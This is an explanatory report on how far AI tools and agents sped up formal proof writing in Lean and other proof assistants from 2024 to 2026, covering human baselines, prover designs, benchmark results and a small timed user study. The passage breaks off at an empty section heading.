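# How much AI has sped up the formalization of mathematics, 2024–2026

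## What formalization involves and how a speedup is measured

Formalization means rewriting mathematics in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step of a proof. The programs that check the proofs are called proof assistants, and established ones include Lean, Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq), HOL Light and Mizar. Mathematicians and computer scientists have used them to check the four colour theorem (2005), the odd-order theorem of group theory (2012) and Kepler's conjecture on packing spheres (2014). Until about 2024, people wrote nearly all formal proof code themselves, and a large project took a team months or years. Language models have since written a growing share of it, and in 2026 AI agents produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

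The speedup is hard to measure because formalization consists of several kinds of work, AI has sped up some more than others, and for most of them nobody recorded how long people used to take.

Autoformalization is the formalization of ordinary mathematical text by an AI system. A prover only searches for a proof of a statement already written in formal language. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, editing files, running Lean, reading the error messages and trying again.

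### Lean, its kernel and its library

Most of the AI work uses Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2013. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) distinguishes Lean from LaTeX, which typesets mathematics without checking it, and from Mathematica, which computes without building proofs. Lean is also not an AI, though an AI can write Lean code.

Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, illustrate the language with a very small theorem. In words: if a natural number n is less than 2, then n + 3 is less than 5, because adding 3 to both sides preserves the inequality. In Lean, with a name added and the letter changed, it looks like this:

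```
theorem small_sum (n : Nat) (h : n < 2) : n + 3 < 5 := by
  exact Nat.add_lt_add_right h 3
```

The first line is the statement. It introduces a natural number `n` and a hypothesis `n < 2`, labeled `h`, and gives the conclusion after the colon. The second line is the proof, which applies an existing lemma, `Nat.add_lt_add_right`, to `h` and the number 3. By this lemma, a strict inequality still holds after the same number is added on the right of both sides.

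Lean expands this into a complete chain of elementary logical steps, and a small component called the kernel checks the chain. The search tools and automation around the kernel may contain errors, but the kernel still checks any proof they produce. Checking is also fast. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* runs several checkers over an export of Lean's whole mathematical library, which is 112 million lines in expanded form, and the fastest finishes in 63 seconds.

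An author can postpone a proof by typing `sorry` in place of the second line. Lean then compiles the file with a warning, and later theorems can use the result as if it were proved. A project usually has many sorries while in progress, and it has none once finished. Authors can also assume a statement as an axiom. This is harder to spot because a theorem can look fully proved when an axiom is used several lemmas earlier, so reviewers run a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on.

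This machinery cannot check whether the statement is the intended one. Suppose someone typed `n < 0` for `n < 2` in the example. No natural number is below 0, so the theorem would be vacuously true, and the kernel would accept a proof of it even with the conclusion `n + 3 = 1000`. A statement is faithful if it means the same as the mathematical text it translates, and someone has to read both to check that it does.

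Almost every project builds on existing formal work. Rammal and colleagues point out that stating a theorem about compact metric spaces first requires formal definitions of metrics, topological spaces and compactness, and the lemmas that connect them. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, supplies such foundations for much of mathematics. Its parts have to fit together, and experienced users review every contribution before it is added.

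### The stages of a project

A formalization project has six stages: choosing definitions, stating the theorems, planning, proving, checking that the statements are faithful, and making the code reusable. The order is approximate, because people often find in the middle of a proof that a definition was wrong.

Textbook definitions rarely go into a proof assistant unchanged, and a poor choice of formal definition makes every later proof more awkward. In *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, Bernstein (2025) gives a detailed account of where his time went. For one paper he needed permutations of the set {0, 1, …, n − 1}. HOL Light's convenient notation for functions works only on whole "types", such as the natural numbers, and he did not see a clean way around this until he asked a mailing list for advice. The solution was to use permutations of all the natural numbers that fix n and every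 number above it. Similarly, Mathlib has no separate definition of a vector space. Users write "module over a field" instead, so that every lemma about modules applies.

Stating theorems formally exposes details that the original paper left out. In *Formalising New Mathematics in Isabelle*, Paulson (2025) describes his formalization of a 2023 breakthrough on Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a two-coloured network must be to guarantee a single-coloured cluster of a given size. An early lemma in the 2023 paper mentions R(k, ℓ^(2/3)). R takes whole numbers, but the paper does not specify whether to round ℓ^(2/3) up or down. This is trivial to fix, but the lemma also holds only when ℓ is large enough, and a single threshold must work across a whole range of another parameter. The paper explains why the same threshold must work across that range only 19 pages later.

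The plan for a long proof is usually a blueprint, a human-readable document that splits the argument into small statements and records which depends on which. A contributor can then prove one lemma without following the whole argument. The formal version can have many more parts than the original paper. The paper that proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result in additive combinatorics, has about 13,000 words and 17 labelled statements. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026) counts at least 910 declarations, or separately named formal items, in the Lean version.

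People then write the proofs, replacing the sorries one by one. Bernstein had expected steady drudgery, but he found himself alternating between a minute of quickly producing many checked lines and a minute of staring at the output. Small remarks in a paper can take many lines to formalize. Paulson needed more than 70 lines for two inequalities in one displayed line of the Ramsey paper, and even then he proved a slightly weaker bound, which was enough. Tao (2023) reported in October, while formalizing one of his own papers, that each line of proof was taking him about an hour. Not knowing Lean had slowed him in his first week, but after that the tools were the obstacle.

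Checking for faithfulness means comparing the formal statements and their underlying definitions with the source. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) reports cases in which the proof was valid but the statement no longer matched the one in the literature. For one of his papers, Bernstein wrote 25 pages that set each theorem beside its formal versions, with annotations. He had spent 27 days writing proofs in two proof assistants, and this review and the rest of its appendix took him another week.

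Code that passes all of this may still be of little use to later users, who want a library interface, meaning general lemmas around each definition that let them work with it without unfolding it. Several designs are usually possible, and *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) explains that they differ vastly in ease of use and that choosing well takes expert knowledge. Some projects skip this stage, which makes them look quicker than projects that do not.

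### How fast people worked before AI

Mathlib is the longest record of human output in formalization. It began in 2017 and had 140,000 lines in 2020 (Rothgang 2025, *Growing mathlib*). By the summer of 2023, when the community finished moving it from Lean 3 to Lean 4, it had roughly a million. It passed 2 million on 28 October 2025 (van Doorn 2025, *2 million*), so the second million took about 27 months, or some 37,000 lines a month. Mennicken had already noted a "fairly consistent rate" in *Plots of mathlib4 and lean4 lines of code over time* (2024). Rammal's slides on *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (2026) put the library at about 2.4 million lines and describe its growth as still only linear, even after coding agents arrived.

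Other counts show a slight upward trend. Between October 2025 and August 2026, Rothgang's figures rose from 230,000 to 285,000 theorems (24 per cent), from 116,000 to 135,000 definitions, and from 650 to 770 contributors. The number of reviewers rose 13 per cent, from 53 to 60. Review is the most likely reason that Mathlib has not grown at the speed of machine-written code. *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) identifies it as the bottleneck, and about 1,500 proposed changes were open in 2025. Most maintainers do this work alongside teaching and administration. Mathlib's growth therefore measures how fast a careful community with limited time works, which is slower than an expert can write proofs.

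A second baseline is the length of formal text relative to ordinary text. The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who built one of the first proof languages, Automath, observed that the formal version of a carefully written book was longer by some constant factor, perhaps 10 or 20. Wiedijk (2000), in *The De Bruijn Factor*, turned this into a definition:

de Bruijn factor = compressed size of the formal text ÷ compressed size of the informal text

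The informal text is the LaTeX or TeX source, and compression with a standard utility removes the effect of long names and indentation. Landau's textbook on the foundations of arithmetic is 42 kilobytes compressed and its Automath translation is 155, a factor of 3.7. Wiedijk's later measurements, on his web page *The "de Bruijn factor"*, range from 0.44 to 8.8, with most near four. Paulson's Ramsey project has a factor of 5.6, which he takes as a sign of its difficulty.

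An average near four is a poor guide to any particular formalization. In the tensor-network project, one chapter went from roughly 240 blueprint lines to 650 lines of Lean, but arguments that needed new supporting lemmas could grow tenfold. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a large Lean formalization of the books behind the odd-order theorem, shows a much wider spread, with one-page source sections taking from 5,034 to 103,572 lines of Lean.

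Records of time are scarcer than records of length. Bernstein published start and end dates for several formalizations that he wrote alone, without AI:

| Subject and proof assistant | Source text | Formal proof | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control bits for permutations, HOL Light, 2020 | 4 pages | 2,150 lines | 15 days |
| Asymptotics of a lattice-security model, HOL Light, 2023 | 13 pages | 9,951 lines | 23 days |
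| Decoding Goppa codes, Lean, 2023 | 5.5 pages | 3,632 lines | 15 days |
| Decoding Goppa codes, HOL Light, 2023 | 5.5 pages | 9,317 lines | 12 days |

He was doing other things in the same periods and kept no log of hours, so the dates give only an upper limit on the time he spent. He also knew the arguments already because he had written the papers. Someone formalizing another person's proof has to understand it first.

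Bernstein quotes two older rules of thumb for how long formalization takes. Thomas Hales, who led the formal proof of Kepler's conjecture, wrote in 2008 that a page of textbook mathematics takes a week, or costs 150 US dollars at an outsourced wage. In 2014, Jeremy Avigad and John Harrison wrote that an expert can at best formalize half a page to a page in a long, uninterrupted day. The Goppa paper's 5.5 pages would take five and a half weeks by Hales's rule and between 6 and 11 days by Avigad and Harrison's. Bernstein's 12 and 15 days fall between these estimates.

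Research breakthroughs usually took longer. Bhavik Mehta, then a doctoral student, formalized the Ramsey result in Lean within five months of its announcement in March 2023. Paulson finished an Isabelle version in 2024, after 251 days and 12,500 lines. He consulted Mehta's code when he got stuck, and still called the project a huge amount of work. Tao and a group of volunteers were faster, formalizing the Freiman–Ruzsa result in three weeks in 2023. The odd-order theorem was among the slowest to formalize. Its original 1963 paper was 255 pages long, and the formal proof had 15 authors and more than 150,000 lines.

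These cases provide a usable baseline for elapsed time on small and medium projects, but there is almost no baseline for human hours. Bernstein looked through the literature and found many line counts, few reports of time, and hardly anything on how the time was spent.

### Four ways to count

Elapsed time is the calendar time from start to finish, however many people or machines took part. It is easy to establish but can mislead, because so much formalization is done in spare time. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, Alex Kontorovich, who led the human effort on the prime number theorem, describes how volunteers working a few hours at the weekend made slow progress on his blueprint until a workshop in June 2025 provided five eight-hour days of work. At four hours a weekend, those forty hours would take ten weeks instead of one, so comparing only the dates would show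 a tenfold speedup without any AI. Elapsed time also hides the scale of machine work, since a thousand agents running for a day have the same elapsed time as one.

Human hours, the time people spend planning, proving, checking and repairing, come closest to what most people want to know. They leave out the cost of computing and the work that earlier contributors put into the library. They also depend on when counting starts. Tao spent most of his first week learning Lean, and for a fair count, researchers have to state whether they include such time. They also have to state whether they include the time engineers spend building an AI system before its first successful run.

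Measuring cost in money makes it possible to add human and machine work together. But volunteers are unpaid, so the recorded cost of most human projects is close to zero, and wages vary widely. Hales's 150 dollars for a week's work comes to less than four dollars an hour. For AI projects, the published figure often covers only model use and leaves out the salaries of the people who supervised the run.

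The number of lines in a formalization doesn't show how long it took to write. Bernstein calls line counts "terribly misleading". His HOL Light version of the Goppa proofs has 2.6 times as many lines as his Lean version but took three days less, though writing it second must have helped. The ratio falls to 1.7 after compression and to 1.2 when the background lemmas are also removed, so most of the apparent difference came from copied text and gaps in the HOL Light library. For the lattice paper, a small script generated many of the 9,951 lines.

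Line counts of human-written code can be misleading too. When Mathlib reached 2 million lines, users who ran standard counting tools found that only about 1.25 million were code and the rest were mostly blank lines and comments. One contributor saw that about half of the lines credited to him came from splitting up other people's files. Line counts are even less reliable for machine-written proofs, because an AI system can write long proofs with little effort. The largest one-page section in *FormaTheoria* is two thirds as long as the entire human proof of the odd-order theorem. This comparison is rough because the languages differ, and it does not mean that the section took two thirds of the work.

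### Why fast proving gives a smaller overall speedup

A speedup is the time or cost of a task without AI divided by the time or cost with it, for a result of the same quality. The speedup for one stage can be very different from the speedup for the whole task.

Suppose a project takes 100 human hours, with 70 spent on proving, 15 on definitions and statements, and 15 on review. If an AI tool makes only the proving 20 times faster, proving takes 3.5 hours and the total falls to 33.5, so the whole project is about three times faster. Even if proving took no time, the other 30 hours would remain, and the project would be about 3.3 times faster.

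This is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 as a limit on what parallel processors could achieve. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, then

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is 0.7 and s is 20. Once s is large, the speedup is far more sensitive to p than to s. If proving took 95 per cent of the hours, the same tool would give a speedup of about 10. The share of time people spent on each stage before AI is therefore crucial, but few projects recorded it.

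The formula also assumes that the other stages take as long as before, which may not be true. If reviewers need twice as long for unfamiliar machine-written code, review in the invented project rises to 30 hours, the total rises to 48.5, and the speedup drops to 2.1. The other stages can also get shorter if AI drafts the definitions or catches errors in the statements. A tenfold speedup of the project would require the 30 hours outside proving to shrink to 10 or less, however good the prover is.

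### Four tests for a claimed speedup

A claim that AI made formalization some number of times faster requires a comparison. The best kind has people do the same task with and without AI, under recorded conditions. Even two human formalizations of one theorem are hard to compare. In the Ramsey case, Paulson could consult Mehta's finished proof but took longer, working in a different system. Often the human time is only an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. A planned duration, such as the five years for the human project on Fermat's Last Theorem, is also only a forecast.

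Who chose the task also matters. Wiedijk suspected that his factors clustered around four because people pick texts that suit their system. Developers of an AI system can do the same, and they also have a reason to publish the runs that went well. Results on tasks that outsiders set in advance are better evidence. Bernstein is careful about this with his own cases, and also reports two papers that he did not formalize, because he thought the missing background would take a few months for each.

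Groundwork can affect the effort a project takes more than the choice of tool does. Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson (2026), in *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL*, report a de Bruijn factor below 1, meaning that the formal proof is shorter than the paper it formalizes, even though it includes arguments the paper omits. They used no language models. They credit good automation and their earlier formalization of the necessary theory of sumsets. An AI system that starts from a finished blueprint, or from a library that people spent years on, has the same kind of head start. A comparison should either give the human side the same starting point or count the earlier work.

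Last, the two products have to be of equal quality, which successful compilation does not establish. Rammal and colleagues grade machine-written code separately on whether the statement is faithful, whether the proof and everything it relies on are genuine, and whether the code meets Mathlib's conventions. They say the library they generated is not yet up to Mathlib's standard. Xie and colleagues found that language models struggled to tell proposed Mathlib changes that were ready to merge from ones that merely compiled. If a machine produces compiling code in a day and an expert produces library code in a month, the ratio of those times is not a speedup, because it leaves out the hours needed to bring the machine's code up to library standard.

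## Provers that close a single stated goal

Proving was the first stage of formalization that AI took over, because a computer can check a proof. The prover doesn't do the rest of a project, from writing the definitions to the final review.

### How a prover learns

A prover starts as a language model that already knows some code and mathematics. Its developers then train it against Lean in a loop:

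1. The model receives a formal statement with `sorry` in place of the proof.
2. It writes a batch of candidate proofs.
3. Lean checks each candidate, which scores 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not.
4. The training program adjusts the model to make proofs like the accepted ones more likely, and the loop continues with new statements.

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a prover from the Chinese company DeepSeek that was trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward. In each round, the model made 32 attempts at each of 256 problems, and Lean graded the resulting 8,192 proofs. In an earlier, simpler phase called expert iteration, the developers collected every proof that Lean accepted and trained the next version of the model on them.

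The model learns little from a problem if all its attempts fail or all succeed, so DeepSeek chose statements that were hard but within reach. ByteDance dropped any statement that its prover already solved in more than a quarter of attempts, according to *Seed-Prover* (2025).

Provers can train without anyone grading their proofs, but they need statements to prove, and people had written too few in formal language. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes one solution. The company trained its Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, and its prover AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them. A mistranslated problem is usually still a usable exercise, but in a formalization project the same mistake would make the result worthless.

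A trained prover also needs many attempts at a hard statement, so its score depends on how many it gets. On miniF2F, a set of 244 test problems mostly from school competitions, DeepSeek's prover solved 82.4 per cent with 32 attempts per problem and 88.9 per cent with 8,192.

### How the main systems differ

Most Lean proofs consist of tactics, commands that each carry out a step such as simplifying an expression or applying a lemma. Some provers write one tactic at a time and use Lean to see what is left to prove after each. Others write a whole proof before submitting it to Lean. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) argues that step-by-step provers use Lean too often and whole-proof provers too rarely.

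AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero, the algorithm that taught itself chess and Go. It explores a tree of possible proof steps, much as a chess program explores possible moves, and Lean works out what remains to be proved after each step. If a problem is too hard, the system generates variations of it, tries to solve those, and trains on the proofs it finds until it can solve the original. Training during the attempt is slow and expensive.

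DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depends on splitting a theorem into subgoals. A large general model first thinks through the problem in words and then writes a formal outline, in which each intermediate claim begins with `have` and ends with `sorry`. An invented example shows the form:

```
theorem two_squares (a b : ℝ) (h : a + b = 2) : 2 ≤ a^2 + b^2 := by
  have h1 : 0 ≤ (a - b)^2 := by sorry
  have h2 : (a + b)^2 = 4 := by sorry
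  nlinarith [h1, h2]
```

The last line derives the theorem from the two claims, since (a − b)² + (a + b)² = 2(a² + b²). A much smaller model then tries to replace each `sorry`, and may use earlier claims to prove later ones. DeepSeek used this method mainly to produce training data. It took problems that the small model could not solve whole but could solve in pieces, joined the proofs of the pieces, and trained the large prover on a few hundred of the resulting proofs, along with the reasoning in words.

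Seed-Prover writes its intermediate claims as separate lemmas, which Lean can check one by one. Proved lemmas go into a pool, and later attempts at the same problem can use them even if the attempt that produced them failed. The system has three settings:

- The light setting revises each attempt 8 to 16 times in response to Lean's error messages and takes one or two hours.
- The medium setting also gives each difficult lemma its own round of revision, and the proofs can exceed 1,000 lines.
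- The heavy setting starts from about 5,000 conjectures about the problem, tries to prove or disprove every one, and after days has a pool of several thousand facts to draw on.

Revision cut the number of attempts needed for one problem from the 2022 Olympiad from 8,192 to the equivalent of at most 256 in the light setting.

Aristotle, from the startup Harmonic, returns to step-by-step search but guides it with a model that reasons in ordinary mathematical language. AxiomProver, from the startup Axiom Math, is a team of AI agents. Neither of the two older designs has prevailed. *Aristotle* (2025) notes that the lead on benchmarks alternated between step-by-step and whole-proof systems over two years.

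### Competition results in 2024 and 2025

AlphaProof became widely known through the International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2024, a six-problem competition for school students. People translated the problems into formal language by hand. Google DeepMind does not name them, but it credits nine Lean experts with helping the project, including Bhavik Mehta, who had formalized the Ramsey result. AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving the formal version. The two systems together scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

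Contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours for all six problems. The AI systems solved one problem within minutes and needed up to three days for the others. Those times exclude the translation and several weeks of training before the competition. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) later reported that AlphaProof, as a tool inside a larger system, used about 27.5 hours on Google's AI chips per problem, which cost about 60 US dollars. That figure does not apply to the Olympiad run, which used AlphaProof differently.

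In 2025, ByteDance's systems solved five of the six Olympiad problems. Of the five, Seed-Prover needed its heavy setting for two, and a separate geometry engine solved the geometry problem in two seconds, again after people had supplied the formal version. Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, lists ByteDance's result as silver and Aristotle's as gold, while the paper *Aristotle* describes both as gold-medal performances. Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, counted several AI systems claiming gold that year, about half of which worked entirely in ordinary language instead of formal proof.

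The last major contest of the year was the Putnam, an undergraduate competition in the United States and Canada. Students get six hours to solve 12 problems. AxiomProver had solved eight by the end of the competition on 6 December and solved the other four over the following days. The first three problems took it 110, 185 and 165 minutes, according to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*. Its proof of the third was 1,333 lines long.

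### Which benchmarks are saturated

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems solve nearly every problem in it, so their scores no longer show which is better. Seed-Prover saturated MiniF2F in July 2025. PutnamBench, a set of past Putnam problems that researchers translated into formal language by hand, took longer. Tsoukalas (2024), one of its creators, presented it as a hard open challenge. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) describes the system that finished the benchmark. The company had built that system to verify software.

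| Date | Prover | Lean problems solved | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Best of several early methods | 1 of 640 | Tsoukalas |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 49 of 658 | Ren and colleagues |
| July 2025 | Seed-Prover | More than half | *Seed-Prover* |
| 22 December 2025 | Aleph | 637 of 672 | Logical Intelligence |
| 6 January 2026 | Aleph | 668 of 672 | Logical Intelligence |
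| 25 August 2026 | Aleph | 672 of 672 | Logical Intelligence |

Aleph averaged 6 hours 9 minutes and $74 per problem. The fastest proof took 2.5 minutes, the slowest took 69.5 hours, and the most expensive problem cost $1,469. Aleph ran Lean about 2,500 times per problem on average. These costs include failed attempts, except those made before a faulty statement was corrected.

Specialized provers may not be necessary for this kind of problem. In *Beyond the Library*, Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) gave 32 randomly chosen PutnamBench problems to a system built on a general coding agent, and it proved all of them for about 5 dollars each. They used a 200-dollar subscription, so this cost is hard to compare with Aleph's.

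Lean Eval, which opened in June 2026, is much harder. Lean FRO's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* describes its problems as difficult theorems that usually have a published proof in ordinary language. The organizers hoped that most would be beyond public AI models at launch. They usually dropped any problem that a single request to Aristotle could solve, which puts Aristotle at a disadvantage in the ranking. By 23 November, Axiom Math's prover ranked first with 264 problems solved. These include the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved in 2025, and John Milnor's 1956 discovery of exotic seven-dimensional spheres. Anyone can propose problems for later releases, so Lean Eval can grow, unlike a fixed set such as PutnamBench.

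Open problems require a prover to find new mathematics as well as formalize it. Tsoukalas and colleagues built AlphaProof Nexus, in which a Gemini model writes and revises a formal proof and can call AlphaProof to fill gaps. In results published in May 2026, it solved 9 of 353 open problems from a catalogue of questions by Paul Erdős and his collaborators, at a few hundred dollars per solved problem, not counting the search through the other 344. It also proved 44 of 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

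One of the nine problems shows how Gemini used AlphaProof as a tool. The question is whether, for all large N, at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N are sums of two numbers, the first with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the second with only those digits in base 4. The answer is no. Gemini wrote an outline with four open claims, and AlphaProof proved three of them in ten minutes but failed on the main one. Gemini then split the main claim into smaller lemmas and revised the outline several more times before calling AlphaProof again, which closed every remaining gap in under three minutes.

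AlphaProof solved none of the nine problems on its own. A simple loop of Gemini and Lean, without AlphaProof, solved all nine but cost more on the hardest ones. When the full system failed, its best attempts often depended on one unproved lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words. Others relied on "known" results that did not exist. Lean exposed both because the unproved steps were still marked `sorry`. Formal results on research problems became more frequent over the summer. By September, Lean FRO's timeline also listed an improved bound on gaps between primes, which an OpenAI model had helped to find and which had a Lean proof.

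### Why a benchmark score is not a speedup

Provers went from solving one PutnamBench problem to solving all of them in about two years. That is a large gain in ability, but it doesn't measure how many hours formalizers saved.

The benchmark supplies the formal statement, but in a real project writing it is part of the work. People translated and cross-checked the Putnam problems, yet Aleph, which also had the problems in English, was able to find 28 faulty statements, about 4 per cent of the set. The company's staff checked each correction by hand, and PutnamBench accepted all 28. The score doesn't include the time people spent translating and checking.

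Benchmarks also mostly stay within mathematics that Mathlib can already express. Kontorovich wrote in September 2025 that he could not state in Lean most of the theorems that interested him, let alone prove them. Even Lean Eval favours problems that need no more than about a page of new definitions. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that their successes were concentrated in areas where Mathlib was mature. One exception in Lean Eval asks for the Jacobian of a curve, a geometric object attached to the curve, but leaves its definition blank, so the solver has to construct it and prove that it has the required properties. Axiom Math's prover solved this problem, which is closer to the work of a real project.

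Nobody timed a person on the same task, either. Olympiad and Putnam contestants write their solutions in ordinary language, so their hours don't measure formal proving. Lines per day are an unreliable measure of relative speed. Aleph's average proof had 924 lines, which works out at about 3,600 lines per day of running time. Bernstein's dates give a rough rate of 240 lines a day for the Lean version of his Goppa proofs. Aleph's rate is 15 times higher, but the mathematics was different and Bernstein's days included more than proving. Tsoukalas and colleagues warn against reading their dollar costs as a comparison with human labour.

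A contest problem's difficulty for people also does not show how hard it is for a prover. In its medium setting, Seed-Prover solved a problem rated 35 on a 0-to-60 scale of Olympiad difficulty, but it needed days in its heavy setting to solve one rated 15. According to *MathAdv* (2026), one reason is that some problems that look hard in words become easy once the formal definitions are written out, and the proof then needs only a suitable example and a few checks. In other cases, the prover's approach was reasonable, but the proof failed because it used a lemma that did not exist or skipped a case.

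A score can also understate a prover's usefulness. PutnamBench supplies no proofs, so the prover has to find the argument, while someone formalizing a paper already has one. A system that fails on a hard contest problem may still be good at proving the routine lemmas that make up most of a formalization.

### What provers did for people formalizing mathematics

Reports from working mathematicians are better evidence of time saved, though the ones about provers are anecdotes without recorded hours. AlphaProof's method appeared in *Nature* in November 2025, and by January 2026 AlphaProof was closing lemmas in the project to formalize the prime number theorem and related results. *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, 2026) describes one of them. An AI coding assistant had drafted the formal version of an inequality, and AlphaProof proved it very quickly. Then a contributor pointed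 out that the statement was wrong. It contained n^(3/2), but Lean treated 3/2 as whole-number division, which rounds down to 1, so the term meant n.

Tao took the blame for not reviewing the draft carefully enough. The team corrected the statement, threw away the proof and opened a new task for the intended inequality. A person proving the lemma might have been suspicious of how easy it was. Tao still judged that such tools clearly reduce the total time a formalization takes, though he did not estimate by how much. He also thought someone would have noticed this mistake when trying to use the lemma.

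Provers can also save time by showing that a statement is false. Otherwise, a formalizer can spend days trying to prove a lemma that is false because of a mistaken definition or a missing hypothesis. Aristotle found four false exercises in Tao's Lean textbook. AlphaProof can disprove statements as well as prove them, and AlphaProof Nexus passes disproofs back to the language model, which then revises its plan.

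In his 2026 post *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, Kevin Buzzard, who leads the human project on Fermat's Last Theorem, describes how an AI formalization tool called Logos found an error he had missed. He needed the theory of finite flat group schemes, a technical part of the proof, and had two chatbots write an exposition of it from classic papers. He read the exposition and gave it to the developers of Logos the day before a workshop. The next day they told him that one claim was false and gave an explicit counterexample. The error was in the chatbots' text, not in the published mathematics, and no one had yet built on the claim in Lean.

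A prover can refute a misstated theorem only if the misstatement is false. If it is true, the prover returns a valid proof of something nobody wanted, as happened with Tao's inequality. AlphaProof Nexus did the same with two of the Erdős problems, whose original wording mentioned only "density", a term with several meanings. The system found proofs under one meaning. After people decided that another was intended and reworded the problems, it solved the corrected versions too.

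## Timed and first-hand evidence from people using AI tools

Only one published study, a small one from 2025, appears to have timed people on the same formalization problems with and without AI tools. The rest of the evidence is less controlled but more recent, and much of it involves AI agents.

### A controlled study with seven participants

For *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026) recruited people who used Lean at least once a month. Each participant received six problems with proofs in ordinary language and had to write the formal statement and formal proof for each. They had one week to do three of the problems without AI tools and another week to do the other three with any AI tools they liked. The researchers randomized the order of the weeks, matched the two sets of problems for difficulty, and took the times from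 screen recordings.

Eight people completed the study between May and August 2025, but one had not recorded the problems separately, which left seven. Three of the seven described themselves as beginners in Lean and four as advanced or expert.

| Problem | Task | Main difficulty in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| N | Solve 12x ≡ 9 (mod 15) | Choosing how to express the set of answers |
| A | Prove a version of the mean value theorem | Little, for anyone who noticed that Mathlib already had it |
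| C | Count the sequences that obey a self-referential divisibility rule | Many small facts about the sizes of finite sets |
| G | Find an angle in an isosceles triangle | Proving that an "obvious" extra point exists |
| T | Show that an open subspace of a Baire space is Baire | Unfolding definitions and handling subspaces |
| V | Count the ways to cover a 2 × 3 board with dominoes and single squares | Stating the problem at all |

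Experienced Lean users on the research team counted an answer as correct only if both the statement and the proof were right. Access to tools raised the chance of a correct answer by 30 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 50. Over 21 attempts with tools and 21 without, that is about six more correct formalizations. Nobody solved problem G.

AI tools had no significant effect on time. The best estimate is 6.6 minutes added per problem, with an interval from 44 minutes saved to 57 minutes added.

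### What the timings can rule out

The participants recorded more than 80 hours of video, or about two hours per problem. Relative to that average, the interval ranges from working about 1.6 times as fast with tools to taking about 1.5 times as long. The tools of mid-2025 therefore probably did not double the participants' speed. But the interval is too wide to show whether the tools saved a useful amount of time or added a similar amount.

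Even these limits are rough. The statistical model accounts for differences in skill and problem difficulty, but it assumes that the tools help everyone equally. If they help some people and slow others down, the real uncertainty is larger, and seven people are too few to determine whether this happens.

The timings also include failed attempts. Participants could leave a problem unfinished, so someone who gave up early looks fast. Suppose people solve 8 of 20 problems in 40 hours without tools, and 14 of 20 in the same time with them. The time per problem is unchanged, but the time per correct result falls from 5 hours to just under 3, a 1.75-fold speedup. The study's results are compatible with such a gain, which a comparison of minutes per problem would not show.

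The no-tools week was harder than ordinary work without a chatbot. Participants had a text editor and Lean but could not use AI-based search engines for Mathlib, and one participant said they missed one of these, LeanSearch, the most. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore have come from finding existing lemmas, and on problem A a good search could find the whole theorem.

### How the participants divided the work

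Five of the seven wrote most of the formal code themselves. They used AI to autocomplete code or find lemmas, and in the recordings they regularly rejected its suggestions.

One participant, who had little experience of Lean or mathematics, left most of the writing to AI. This person pasted problem N into both ChatGPT and Claude, then spent an hour copying code into Lean and error messages back into the chats. Later, in five minutes, the participant sent eight requests to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and accepted seven of the answers outright. The proof was the participant's only correct answer out of six, and it took about three times as long as the average for that problem.

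The seventh participant used nine different tools. For the same problem, they had a prover called Kimina write a complete proof, adjusted it by hand, and began deleting it 30 seconds later. The final version was much simpler and mostly the participant's own work, so the finished file shows little of the time spent using AI.

After the study, one participant complained that the tools mostly could not prove even very simple things, despite their strong benchmark results. Another wanted to leave a lemma as `sorry` and carry on with the main theorem while a tool proved the lemma in the background. Coding agents can now do this, but they became popular only after the study.

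Collins and colleagues followed it with a survey in October and November 2025. Forty people responded, and the researchers kept the 31 who had some formalization experience and gave substantial answers. Four already used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Among the 27 who described how they would like to work in future, 19 wanted AI to automate core parts of formalization, but only 11 mentioned using it to discover proofs. Eighteen wanted to keep control of strategy or the creative work, and another four never wanted to use AI. Unreliability was the most common complaint, including among frequent users.

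The respondents came mainly from mailing lists and the social network X, so they may not be typical of mathematicians. Still, if people choose to keep planning proofs themselves, the time they spend planning limits the overall speedup.

### The missing study of people with agents

No controlled study appears to have repeated this comparison with coding agents. This is the main gap in the evidence, because agents have done most of the large formalizations since then.

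Researchers do run controlled experiments on the agents themselves. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (November 2026) describes one in which an agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol attempts each of 60 proof tasks six times, three with access to a particular Lean library and three without. For each of the 360 attempts, the researchers measure the time, the tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and the length of the proof. This is far more data than seven volunteers can provide, but the experiment measures how much the library helps the agent and does not record how many hours people spend.

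### An Isabelle experiment with two source texts

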